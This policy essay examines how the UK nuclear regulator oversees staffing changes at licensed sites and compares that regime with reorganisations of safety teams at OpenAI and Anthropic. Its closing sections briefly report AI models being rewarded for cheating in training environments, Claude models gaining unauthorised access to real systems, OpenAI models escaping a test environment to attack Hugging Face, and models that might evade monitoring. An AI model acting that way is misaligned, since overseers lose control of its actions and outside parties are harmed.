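A staged baseline depends on knowing roughly when each stage will start, but EDF's dates have moved both earlier and later. In June 2021 EDF decided to begin defuelling Dungeness B, which it had expected to run until 2028. In December 2024 it extended the planned lives of the four AGR stations still operating, by one year at Hartlepool and Heysham 1 and by two years at Heysham 2 and Torness.

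ONR expects licensees to allow for the effect of life extensions on the baseline. As closure approaches, a station may stop taking apprentices, leave vacancies open and let people plan their retirement around the closing date. If the licensee then extends the station's life by two years, it needs operators and maintenance staff it was about to lose. It also needs specialists, who are hard to replace, to do more analysis of how the reactor is ageing.

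Suppose four of a station's 12 reactor specialists intend to retire when it closes in 2028. In 2027 the company decides to keep it running until 2030, but a replacement specialist takes four years to qualify. Unless the company can recruit qualified people or persuade the four to stay, the station will run for its last two years with eight specialists. This shortage could make the extension unsafe even if the reactor is fit to keep running. The company should arrange the staffing before it announces the new date.

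Extensions also disrupt plans for the next stage. A defuelling team that finishes at one station may have expected to move to another, and now has a two-year gap. NRS may have recruited people to take over a site that EDF is still operating.

The best precaution is for the licensee to keep enough operators and reactor specialists for the latest plausible closure date, and to have defuelling plans and qualified crews ready for the earliest. This costs more than planning for a single date because some staff will be available before or after the station needs them, but it is still likely to be cheaper than trying to rehire specialists who have retired.

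### Merging Dounreay with Magnox

Nuclear Restoration Services, which received the two AGR sites, had recently been through a merger. In April 2023, when it was still called Magnox Ltd and had 12 sites, it absorbed Dounreay's licensee, Dounreay Site Restoration Ltd.

One argument for merging is that small sites struggle to keep scarce specialists. If five sites each need a criticality adviser for two days a week, each may have one part-time adviser and no cover. A merged company can employ two full-time advisers who cover for each other.

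A single licensee also avoids British Energy's problem of 1999, when engineers at one licensee might have had to advise another's stations.

The main risk for Dounreay is that a larger company may move the site's specialists to more urgent work elsewhere. Dounreay's experimental reactors and fuel plants are very different from a Magnox power station, so a manager who treats two people with the same job title as duplicates could remove the only one who understands a particular building. A sensible baseline for the merged company would state how much time each shared specialist should spend on each site and identify the posts that need knowledge of Dounreay.

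### Simpler control at low-hazard sites

A site with little radioactive material left can use a simpler process for organisational change than a working reactor. ONR accepts this at lower-hazard sites, typically those holding less radioactive material than the quantities above which the Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations (REPPIR) apply.

ONR considers a simpler, flexible process particularly important as a site approaches care and maintenance, the long quiet period before final clearance. The licensee may have to reduce its staff from dozens to a handful within a year or two. ONR still expects a risk assessment for this change.

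Suppose an invented site plans to go from 60 people to six. Separate full proposals for every team would take up much of the time of the people who are trying to finish the work. One plan could instead cover the whole reduction in three steps:

1. Twenty people leave after the site has sent away its last packaged waste.
2. Fifteen leave after engineers have shown that the remaining building is safe without powered ventilation.
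3. Nineteen leave after the remaining six have run the site on their own for three months, with the others available to help.

At each step a competent person checks the evidence and signs a short record. The three-month trial is worth running because it may reveal small jobs that nobody listed, such as clearing a drain that would otherwise flood a waste store.

The process would be unsuitable for a site whose records understate its hazard. If workers open an old vault and find more waste than the records show, the licensee should stop the reduction and return to the full process. "Low hazard" refers to radioactivity, so demolition at a low-hazard site can still kill workers. The licensee has to justify the staffing for demolition under general health and safety law instead of LC 36.

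### Cutting too early and cutting too late

Dounreay provides the clearest evidence of the harm from cutting staff too early. It lost much of the expertise it needed for the clean-up within four years of when it stopped producing power. The unions at Sellafield, which had an interest in protecting jobs, complained of staff cuts there, and the inspectors agreed with them.

The harm from keeping too many people is less obvious. The money for staff comes from decommissioning funds, so keeping posts that no longer serve a purpose leaves less for dismantling. Delay can also prolong a hazard, as with the old waste silos at Sellafield. After the Hunterston B licence was granted, ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, called it "vital" to make timely progress with decommissioning and dismantling.

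Licensees also face political pressure to keep posts. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *UK’s decommissioning mission continues to expand*, the energy minister, Michael Shanks, welcomed the Hinkley Point B transfer partly because it would support about 250 skilled jobs. Supporting local employment is a reasonable aim, but it does not establish that the site needs 250 people for nuclear safety.

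The two completed defuelling programmes are some evidence that EDF kept enough fuel handlers. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA group and EDF deliver successful AGR defueling milestone* (2025) reports that both finished on time and on budget, which would have been difficult with too few. This is the customer's account, and it does not show whether a smaller workforce could have done the same.

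The costs of keeping too many or too few staff depend on the stage a station has reached. Suppose a station costs £50 million a year to run while it contains fuel, and each employee costs £100,000 a year. Three extra fuel handlers for three years would cost £900,000, while a three-month delay to defuelling would cost £12.5 million. The extra staff would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of such a delay by about seven percentage points, before counting any benefit to safety.

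Once the fuel has gone, the same three people cost £300,000 a year and no longer prevent that delay, so the licensee should retrain them or let them go. It is reasonable to keep extra staff until the evidence shows that a hazard has gone, and then to cut the number promptly.

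## How ONR has judged licensees' changes, 2019 to 2026

In November 2025, while Hinkley Point B was preparing to dismantle its reactors, ONR inspected the site's staffing risks and its move to a "deconstruction organisation". ONR's published summary, *Hinkley Point B* (2026), gives a Green rating for LC 36, meaning that ONR planned no formal action. An Amber rating means that ONR will seek improvement, usually by raising a regulatory issue, which is a problem that it tracks until the licensee has dealt with it. Level 4 issues are the least serious.

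These summaries are the main public evidence of how ONR applies LC 36. They are short and rarely give the category of a change.

### The three stages of an inspection

ONR suggests in its April 2026 guide that inspectors work in three stages, with the effort on each depending on the problems they find.

ONR inspectors first test whether people at every level, from the board to the workforce, understand the licensee's arrangements for controlling organisational change. Some questions are only for the board and executives, such as whether they know they must oversee complex changes and check that the changes achieve their aims.

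In the second stage, inspectors test whether the licensee has enough people and money for its planned work. They check that it has an action to address each vulnerability and that it tracks useful indicators. They treat it as a warning sign if serious problems emerge when the licensee approves or reviews its baseline, presumably because its routine checks should have found them sooner. They may also consider whether the licensee looks for organisational weaknesses when it investigates incidents.

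In the third stage, inspectors choose changes from the register and follow each one from its category and risk assessment to the completion of its actions and the review afterwards. They may also ask for the opinion of the licensee's internal regulator, the team that checks safety independently of the managers who run the plant.

### What 19 inspections found

This section uses a sample of 19 inspections between October 2021 and June 2026 in which ONR rated compliance with LC 36. ONR rated 13 Green, six Amber and none worse. The sample came from keyword searches of ONR's website, one of which looked for Amber ratings, so it is neither random nor complete and probably exaggerates the share of poor results. Nine of the inspections were at Sellafield, and none were at Springfields, Barrow or Rosyth.

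The table counts the faults in 11 of the 19 inspections (all six rated Amber and five of those rated Green). One inspection can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Inspections | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people, or vacancies that were hard to fill | 4 | Sellafield (3), Devonport |
| Baseline incomplete, or unable to show that staffing was adequate | 4 | AWE (3), Devonport |
| Weak or immature management of vulnerabilities | 4 | AWE (3), Devonport |
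| No adequate plan for future staffing | 2 | Sellafield (2) |
| Concern about the cumulative effect of changes | 2 | Dounreay, Sellafield |
| Change made before approval | 1 | Sellafield |
| Unclear categories | 1 | AWE |
| Papers sent to ONR too late | 1 | Nuclear Waste Services |

The three AWE inspections followed up the same problem, so they are not independent evidence that weak baselines are common. None of the 11 summaries mentions a change that was clearly put in too low a category, an enabling action left open or a missing review after a change. The summaries leave out so much that this is only weak evidence that such faults are rare.

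### Reorganisations that ONR could see coming

Urenco's enrichment site at Capenhurst is the best example of early contact. Its "One Capenhurst" programme reorganised the chemical plant, the engineering and projects group, and the internal oversight team. Judging by ONR's examples, it was probably Category 2 or higher. Urenco sent ONR a paper on the principles of the change in 2022, then separate proposals for the parts, many of which depended on one another. According to ONR's *Capenhurst Works (UUK)* (2024), the inspector had followed the programme since December 2022.

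In August 2024, shortly before the reorganisation was due to start on 1 September, the inspector interviewed key staff, held a group discussion with the engineering managers and examined the database of actions. Senior managers described the new organisation clearly and consistently, but people lower down were less sure of it. The purpose of internal assurance in the new structure was also unclear. ONR still rated the inspection Green and judged the programme ready to start, provided that it passed Urenco's own readiness review. It advised Urenco to clarify the role of internal assurance during the change. This response was fairly lenient, since the internal assurance team might have to challenge the reorganisation itself.

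Nuclear Waste Services was formed in April 2024, when the licensee of the low-level waste repository in Cumbria merged with another waste company. ONR lists the merger of a licensee as an example of a Category 1 change. In autumn 2025 the company ran a voluntary exit scheme. In March 2026 an inspector examined whether it had completed the actions from the merger and how it had handled the exit scheme. ONR's *LLW Repository* (2026) gives a Green rating and reports one minor shortfall, which was that the papers on the exit scheme reached ONR too late for it to have much influence. The delay arguably mattered more than this suggests, because a licensee can't easily get people back once they have accepted an exit payment.

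Two cases come from Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset. A supplier known as NS changed owner, and ONR assessed the licensee's proposal for managing the change. ONR inspectors and the Environment Agency then checked whether the licensee could still control NS's work for it. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) gives a Green rating.

In February 2026 ONR inspected the station's quality department, which had been through several reorganisations. The department had enough qualified people for its core work, but the licensee had not fully established controls over how it would develop as the project grew. ONR rated the inspection Amber under LC 17, which covers management systems (*Hinkley Point C*, 2026), so it is outside the sample. A count of LC 36 ratings will therefore miss some problems with organisational change.

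The sample contains little on operating stations. ONR's *Heysham 2* (2023) reports a Green rating for an inspection of how managers at one such station oversaw organisational change and kept enough qualified staff.

Dounreay is now merged with the former Magnox company. ONR's *Dounreay* (2026) gives the site a Green rating for June 2026, with minor shortfalls. But the inspector warned that the volume of past and future change, including planned retirements, might affect the licensee's ability to keep the site safe and secure. ONR asked for further assurance that the licensee was managing these risks, including how it filled vacated posts, and will follow this up at routine meetings.

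### Shortages at Sellafield and Devonport

Most of the serious staffing problems in the sample did not begin with a proposal to reorganise. In August 2022 inspectors examined compliance with LC 36 across the Sellafield site. They praised the company for naming emergency successors for all its executives and senior managers, and for putting changes in that group through its LC 36 process. They also found that vacancies were hard to fill and that programmes sometimes stalled for lack of people. Staffing regularly fell below minimum safety manning levels, and the site took measures to compensate. Sellafield Ltd's internal regulator had reported the same situation to the company's nuclear safety committee.

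ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2023) nevertheless gives a Green rating for LC 36. The rating does not reflect the most important finding, the shortages. The inspector dealt with those separately, by recommending that ONR move organisational capability at most of the site from routine to enhanced attention, a higher level of regulatory oversight.

In October 2023, ONR found that managers at Sellafield's oldest Magnox fuel storage ponds routinely failed to meet minimum safety manning levels and had no clear operating plan. It rated compliance with LC 36 Amber but raised no new issue, because the licensee was already working on a plan and other ONR staff were overseeing the problem.

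A month later inspectors visited Spent Fuel Services, another part of Sellafield. It had about 370 posts of its own and relied on another department for about 200 engineering and maintenance posts. Around 90% of the plant engineer posts were filled, but the group of reliability engineers, who deal with the long-term ageing of the plant, was about 42% short.

The inspectors also sampled one change from each department. Spent Fuel Services had handled its change adequately. The engineering department had gone ahead with a management meeting without a quorum, despite significant objections from an important stakeholder, and had made changes before anyone approved them. ONR (2023) rated the inspection Amber. The failure was much like British Energy's in the 1990s, although the licensee now had a formal duty to follow its own procedure.

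ONR gave better ratings elsewhere on the site. It rated an effluent plant Green in February 2024. In September 2024 it rated THORP, a former reprocessing plant, Green for staffing but Amber for training. It rated the special nuclear materials plants Green in November 2024 and again in October 2025, and the final decommissioning group Green in December 2024. These ratings cover different parts of the site, so they do not show that the ponds or Spent Fuel Services had recovered.

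The latest Amber rating concerns two of Sellafield's old waste silos, which the company is merging into one operating unit. ONR examined them over the 12 months to March 2026. ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026) acknowledges that the merger had already brought benefits, and it rates training, competence and operating instructions Green. But it was unclear how the merged unit would operate, and planning for people and skills was not mature enough to support safe and effective waste removal. ONR said it would raise a Level 3 issue.

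ONR inspected Devonport, the dockyard that maintains the Navy's nuclear submarines, in early 2022 after a series of incidents and changes in managers' responsibilities. ONR's *Devonport Royal Dockyard (DRDL), compliance inspection of Licence Condition (LC) 36* (2022) describes high workloads, excessive hours and posts that depended on one person. Slow recruitment and disputes over priorities left vacancies open for long periods, which added to everyone else's workload. Plant managers understood their own parts of the baseline and could show that they had the minimum crew, so ONR saw no immediate risk. It rated the site Amber because nobody was governing the baseline effectively as a whole.

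Devonport dockyard had been under enhanced attention since 2014. ONR's *Devonport Royal Dockyard* (2025) gives a Green rating for leadership in October 2025, in the last of a series of inspections. ONR has since returned the site to routine attention, citing progress in organisational capability among other things, according to The Construction Index. The long period of enhanced attention suggests that closer oversight can help, but that it works slowly.

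### The notices served on AWE

ONR has taken formal enforcement action over organisational change at least once. In June 2019 it served improvement notices on AWE, the nuclear weapons company, over how AWE assessed the risks of organisational changes. It served two identical notices because Aldermaston and Burghfield have separate licences. ONR's *Improvements required at AWE* (2019) explains that an earlier enforcement letter, targeted inspections and advice had not fixed the problem.

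AWE had until January 2021 to comply. ONR then extended the deadline to December, citing good progress, the pandemic and the Ministry of Defence's decision to change how AWE was run. ONR's *AWE Improvement Notices extended* (2021) adds that AWE was operating safely and that the extra time would not increase the risk.

By October 2021 AWE was clearly going to miss the second deadline. The baseline was still incomplete, so an assessment of a proposed change might overlook some safety roles. AWE's rules for categorising changes needed to be clearer, and managers had no credible plans to address concerns raised by the company's own reviewers. In ONR's *LC36 Compliance Inspection* (2021), the inspector rated the work Amber but judged a second extension disproportionate, because more targeted enforcement could secure the remaining work.

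That turned out to be a letter of advice. In January 2022 inspectors sampled four organisational changes and found that AWE had managed them all adequately. The baseline had improved, but AWE could not show that it was managing vulnerabilities in its maintenance department. ONR's *Compliance with meeting the requirements of LC36 Improvement Notices* (2022) gives another Amber rating.

Failing to comply with an improvement notice is an offence, so ONR could have considered prosecution. Under ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, inspectors work out a baseline level of enforcement from the gap between what a company does and what it should do, then adjust it for company-specific and wider strategic factors. ONR's leniency is defensible because AWE was making progress and the four changes were sound. But AWE missed a legal deadline that ONR had already extended, and ONR then used a weaker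 form of enforcement than the improvement notice.

The remaining work took another year. ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2023) records a Green rating in January 2023, more than three and a half years after the notices. The maintenance department still could not show that its baseline included all the relevant staff, and ONR said it would raise a new issue about this.

### The power to halt a change

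None of these summaries mentions a direction to halt a change or a prosecution under LC 36, but they cover only part of ONR's work, so either may have happened elsewhere. In *LC36* (2021), an earlier edition of the inspection guide, ONR told staff that it "does not routinely use" its primary powers under the condition. It preferred derived powers, or closer monitoring while the licensee carried out the change.

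If ONR has never halted a change, early contact with licensees may be the reason. The Capenhurst case supports this, because an inspector who sees a plan nearly two years ahead can raise concerns before managers commit to it. The power to halt a change may also be useful as a threat, since it gives licensees a good reason to settle ONR's objections.

But the power to halt a change may instead be too weak for the problems ONR usually finds. The storage ponds were persistently short of staff, and there was no change to halt. Spent Fuel Services had already made its change, and ONR received the papers on Nuclear Waste Services' exit scheme too late to have much influence.

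Early contact probably reduces the need to halt large, planned reorganisations. It is much less useful against shortages, where ONR has to rely on the duty in paragraph 1 to provide adequate resources. ONR did not serve a notice over the shortages at Sellafield or Devonport, although it found signs that both had too few people. Figures on how many proposals licensees changed or withdrew after talking to ONR would be better evidence than the apparent absence of directions, which fits both explanations.

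### Whether ONR asks too much

The government's 2025 regulatory taskforce, whose recommendations ministers accepted in March 2026, dealt mainly with safety cases and licensing. Its criticism of excessive caution could also apply to LC 36, because an organisational change needs a written justification too.

The enforcement record contains little evidence that ONR is heavy-handed about organisational change. It did no more than send AWE a letter, raised no new issue over missed manning levels at the ponds, and allowed Urenco to proceed before a question about internal assurance was resolved. It usually responded to an Amber rating by raising an issue and checking on progress.

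A stronger criticism is that ONR asks for too much paperwork. The two formal findings from its 2022 inspection of Sellafield required the company to refer to more of its existing procedures in a compliance table and to check that it was keeping a full set of records. Neither would have added a qualified person to a shift. Records matter because nobody can check a change that a licensee has not documented, but ONR could reasonably demand less cross-referencing and more evidence that vacancies are being filled.

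ONR says it is already becoming more proportionate, and in its 2024–25 annual report it describes streamlining and reducing its regulatory controls. An earlier government review, the *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022*, judged ONR's record on safety and security to be good but recommended ways to improve its efficiency and its dealings with licensees.

Simpler forms and shorter procedures could improve safety if managers then followed the process before making a change. Cutting the early discussions or the sampling of registers would be riskier, because ONR would find out about more changes after staff had left.

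## Safety teams in AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on specialists whose loss may have no visible effect for years. Some test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Others work on alignment, which means making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. An AI company can reorganise or close these teams without first justifying the change to a regulator, much as nuclear companies could before LC 36.

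### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and promised the work 20% of the computing power (compute) it had "secured to date". Alignment research needs compute as well as staff because it involves running experiments on large models.

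The pledge was hard to check. Quartz relayed one insider's account that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount was fixed in 2023, however much the company bought later. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge and doubles its capacity every year. On the more generous reading, the team gets 20 units a year, and its share of the total falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. On the other reading, it gets five units a year, and its share falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

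Half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained publicly that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, according to Goldman (2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In late May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 2024). By August, another eight researchers had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company (Fortune, 2024).

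The evidence does not fully support the Lawfare article's conclusion that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. A company can close a team and keep its function, just as a nuclear licensee can remove a post and keep the role. Some of the research may have continued elsewhere in OpenAI. But if the accounts of the missing compute are right, the function was already short of resources while the team existed. To judge whether the function survived, an outsider would need to know which projects continued, who worked on them and how much compute they received.

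### Safety and research under one executive

OpenAI formed a second team, Preparedness, in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. By the spring of 2025, two heads of the team had left the role within a year, and OpenAI said the work was spread across several teams.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained in a memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. This is a good reason for safety staff to work closely with researchers, but a weaker one for the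 head of safety to report to an executive who also runs research.

OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to the Financial Times. Constantin (2026), summarising the newspaper's account in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

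OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team.

Other senior people left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. OpenAI had earlier closed its teams on "AGI readiness" (preparing for AI as capable as people) and mission alignment. OpenAI gets more press coverage than most of its rivals, so this long list is poor evidence that it treats its safety staff worse than those rivals do.

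### Anthropic's temporary transfers

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

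The company was also creating reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use and reinstated those only after repairing them.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It acknowledged that its work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Even a large transfer of staff can leave a function uncovered if nobody has identified it, which a nuclear baseline is meant to prevent.

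This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not give the total number of engineers, so the share Anthropic moved is unknown. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, reports that the company was also hiring 32 safety and security specialists. If Anthropic filled those posts and kept the people, the increase would be more lasting than the one from the transfers.

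### What current rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the first paragraph of LC 36, the duty to provide adequate resources. Companies that sign it agree to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks and give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But signing is voluntary, and the code neither sets staffing numbers nor requires companies to justify a reorganisation beforehand.

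California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Under the Act as enacted in 2025, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The company can therefore justify the change after making it, and a company that halves the team responsible for its framework without changing the framework itself may not have to publish anything. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to halt a reorganisation.

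In May 2026 OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the Californian law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. OpenAI could include the loss of key safety staff among those conditions. A reorganisation would then prompt a review of the models that depended on those people, as it would at a nuclear site.

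Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Both triggers concern the technology. The executives who can propose updates include the head of safety systems, a job Jain held on an interim basis from July 2026.

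In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy its Preparedness team was set up to support, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The Preparedness change as a nuclear licensee would assess it

Judging by ONR's examples, a nuclear licensee would probably put a change like the one to the Preparedness team in Category 2, because that change affected a whole department with a safety role.

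OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the nearest public equivalent to a list of the functions the company needed and who held them. It has three "tracked" categories of dangerous capability, which OpenAI measures before releasing a model, and five "research" categories that are harder to measure, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do during a test. OpenAI (2023) had earlier made its Preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills and coordinating outside audits.

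| Function | Holder after July 2026, on OpenAI's account | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Assess biological and chemical risk | A research leader under Jain | Number of staff before and after |
| Assess cyber risk | A research leader under Jain | Number of staff before and after |
| Assess AI self-improvement | A research leader under Jain | Number of staff before and after |
| Study the five research categories | Nobody named | Whether each one has an owner |
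| Combine the findings | Presumably Jain | Whether she has staff for this |
| Manage drills and coordinate audits | Nobody named | Whether this work continues |

A short press statement would not normally cover every function, so the gaps in the middle column do not show that OpenAI dropped the work. A nuclear inspector would ask for the names of the people responsible for each function the statement omits.

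Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. This matters because some risks involve more than one category. OpenAI's own framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act for long periods without direction might get past the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an expert on autonomous models might each see only part of that danger.

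Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack made a combined view of the risks look more valuable. If Jain has enough people and time to provide that view, OpenAI may have lost very little from the change.

There is no public evidence of an independent assessment of the change, although OpenAI may have made one internally. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff, but that was about the company's focus in general. A nuclear licensee would also have to consider the other events of that month together, because each could look manageable in isolation. These were the new reporting line, the departure of the head of safety systems and the redistribution of Preparedness work.

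Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The board can overrule executives, so it could presumably have blocked the reorganisation too. OpenAI's statement does not mention the board or the advisory group. Neither the Californian law nor the EU code gives a regulator ONR's power to halt an organisational change.

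### Reasons to borrow the nuclear approach

A company can cut safety work without any immediate effect on what it sells. If an AI company halves the team that looks for dangerous capabilities, it may release its next model sooner and earn just as much from it. Similarly, British Energy could generate electricity with too few graphite specialists. An AI company racing its competitors or preparing to sell shares has an extra reason to put off safety work.

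Outsiders also see very little of these changes. They learned about the Preparedness change at OpenAI from a newspaper more than two weeks later, and the company then disputed whether it had happened. A dated record of the old and new roles, naming whoever checked the change, would have settled most of the dispute. It might also have helped OpenAI show that every function was still assigned to a competent person.

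The case for applying the nuclear approach to AI companies would be stronger with better evidence of harm. Independent inspectors established what Dounreay and British Energy could no longer do. The public evidence about OpenAI's safety teams consists mainly of resignations, leaks and company statements. This justifies asking questions, but it cannot establish that a particular reorganisation made a model more dangerous.

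### Reasons for caution

AI companies do not need a licence to develop a model, so regulators have no licence to which they could attach a condition like LC 36. A company could adopt the same process voluntarily, but a manager who filled in the form after the change, as some did at British Energy, would face only internal consequences. A voluntary process would need an outside assessor with access to staff and records and the company's permission to publish criticism.

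Working out which people a company needs is a harder problem. A nuclear licensee can start from its safety case, but AI companies have few settled equivalents. OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of assessing harmful manipulation. Nobody could calculate from this how many alignment researchers the company should employ. This is a strong objection to fixed staffing numbers, but a much weaker one to a list of functions with a named, competent person for each, because a company can write that list before it knows how large each team should be.

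The work also changes quickly, and Anthropic might have lost time if it had needed to give a regulator 20 working days' notice before moving 150 engineers. But moving product engineers into security would probably get a low grade under the nuclear process if they were not already doing safety work, and the company could go ahead once it had recorded the change. Advance notice would mainly apply to changes that took people away from safety.

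Finally, a rule could preserve a poor structure. Protecting the Superalignment team would have done little good if it still had too little compute. Separate safety teams may also know too little about how colleagues build the models. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. It expects that working more closely with the people who own those environments will make its checks more precise. That supports Brockman's argument for integration, although reviewers may find it harder to reject the work of owners they work with closely.

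LC 36 avoids some of this danger because it lets a licensee choose any structure it can justify. An AI version would have to do the same, and it could not just count the people in teams with "safety" in their names. Anthropic notes in its published safety roadmap that many of its goals need work from many departments, and a count of its safety team would have missed most of the 150 engineers.
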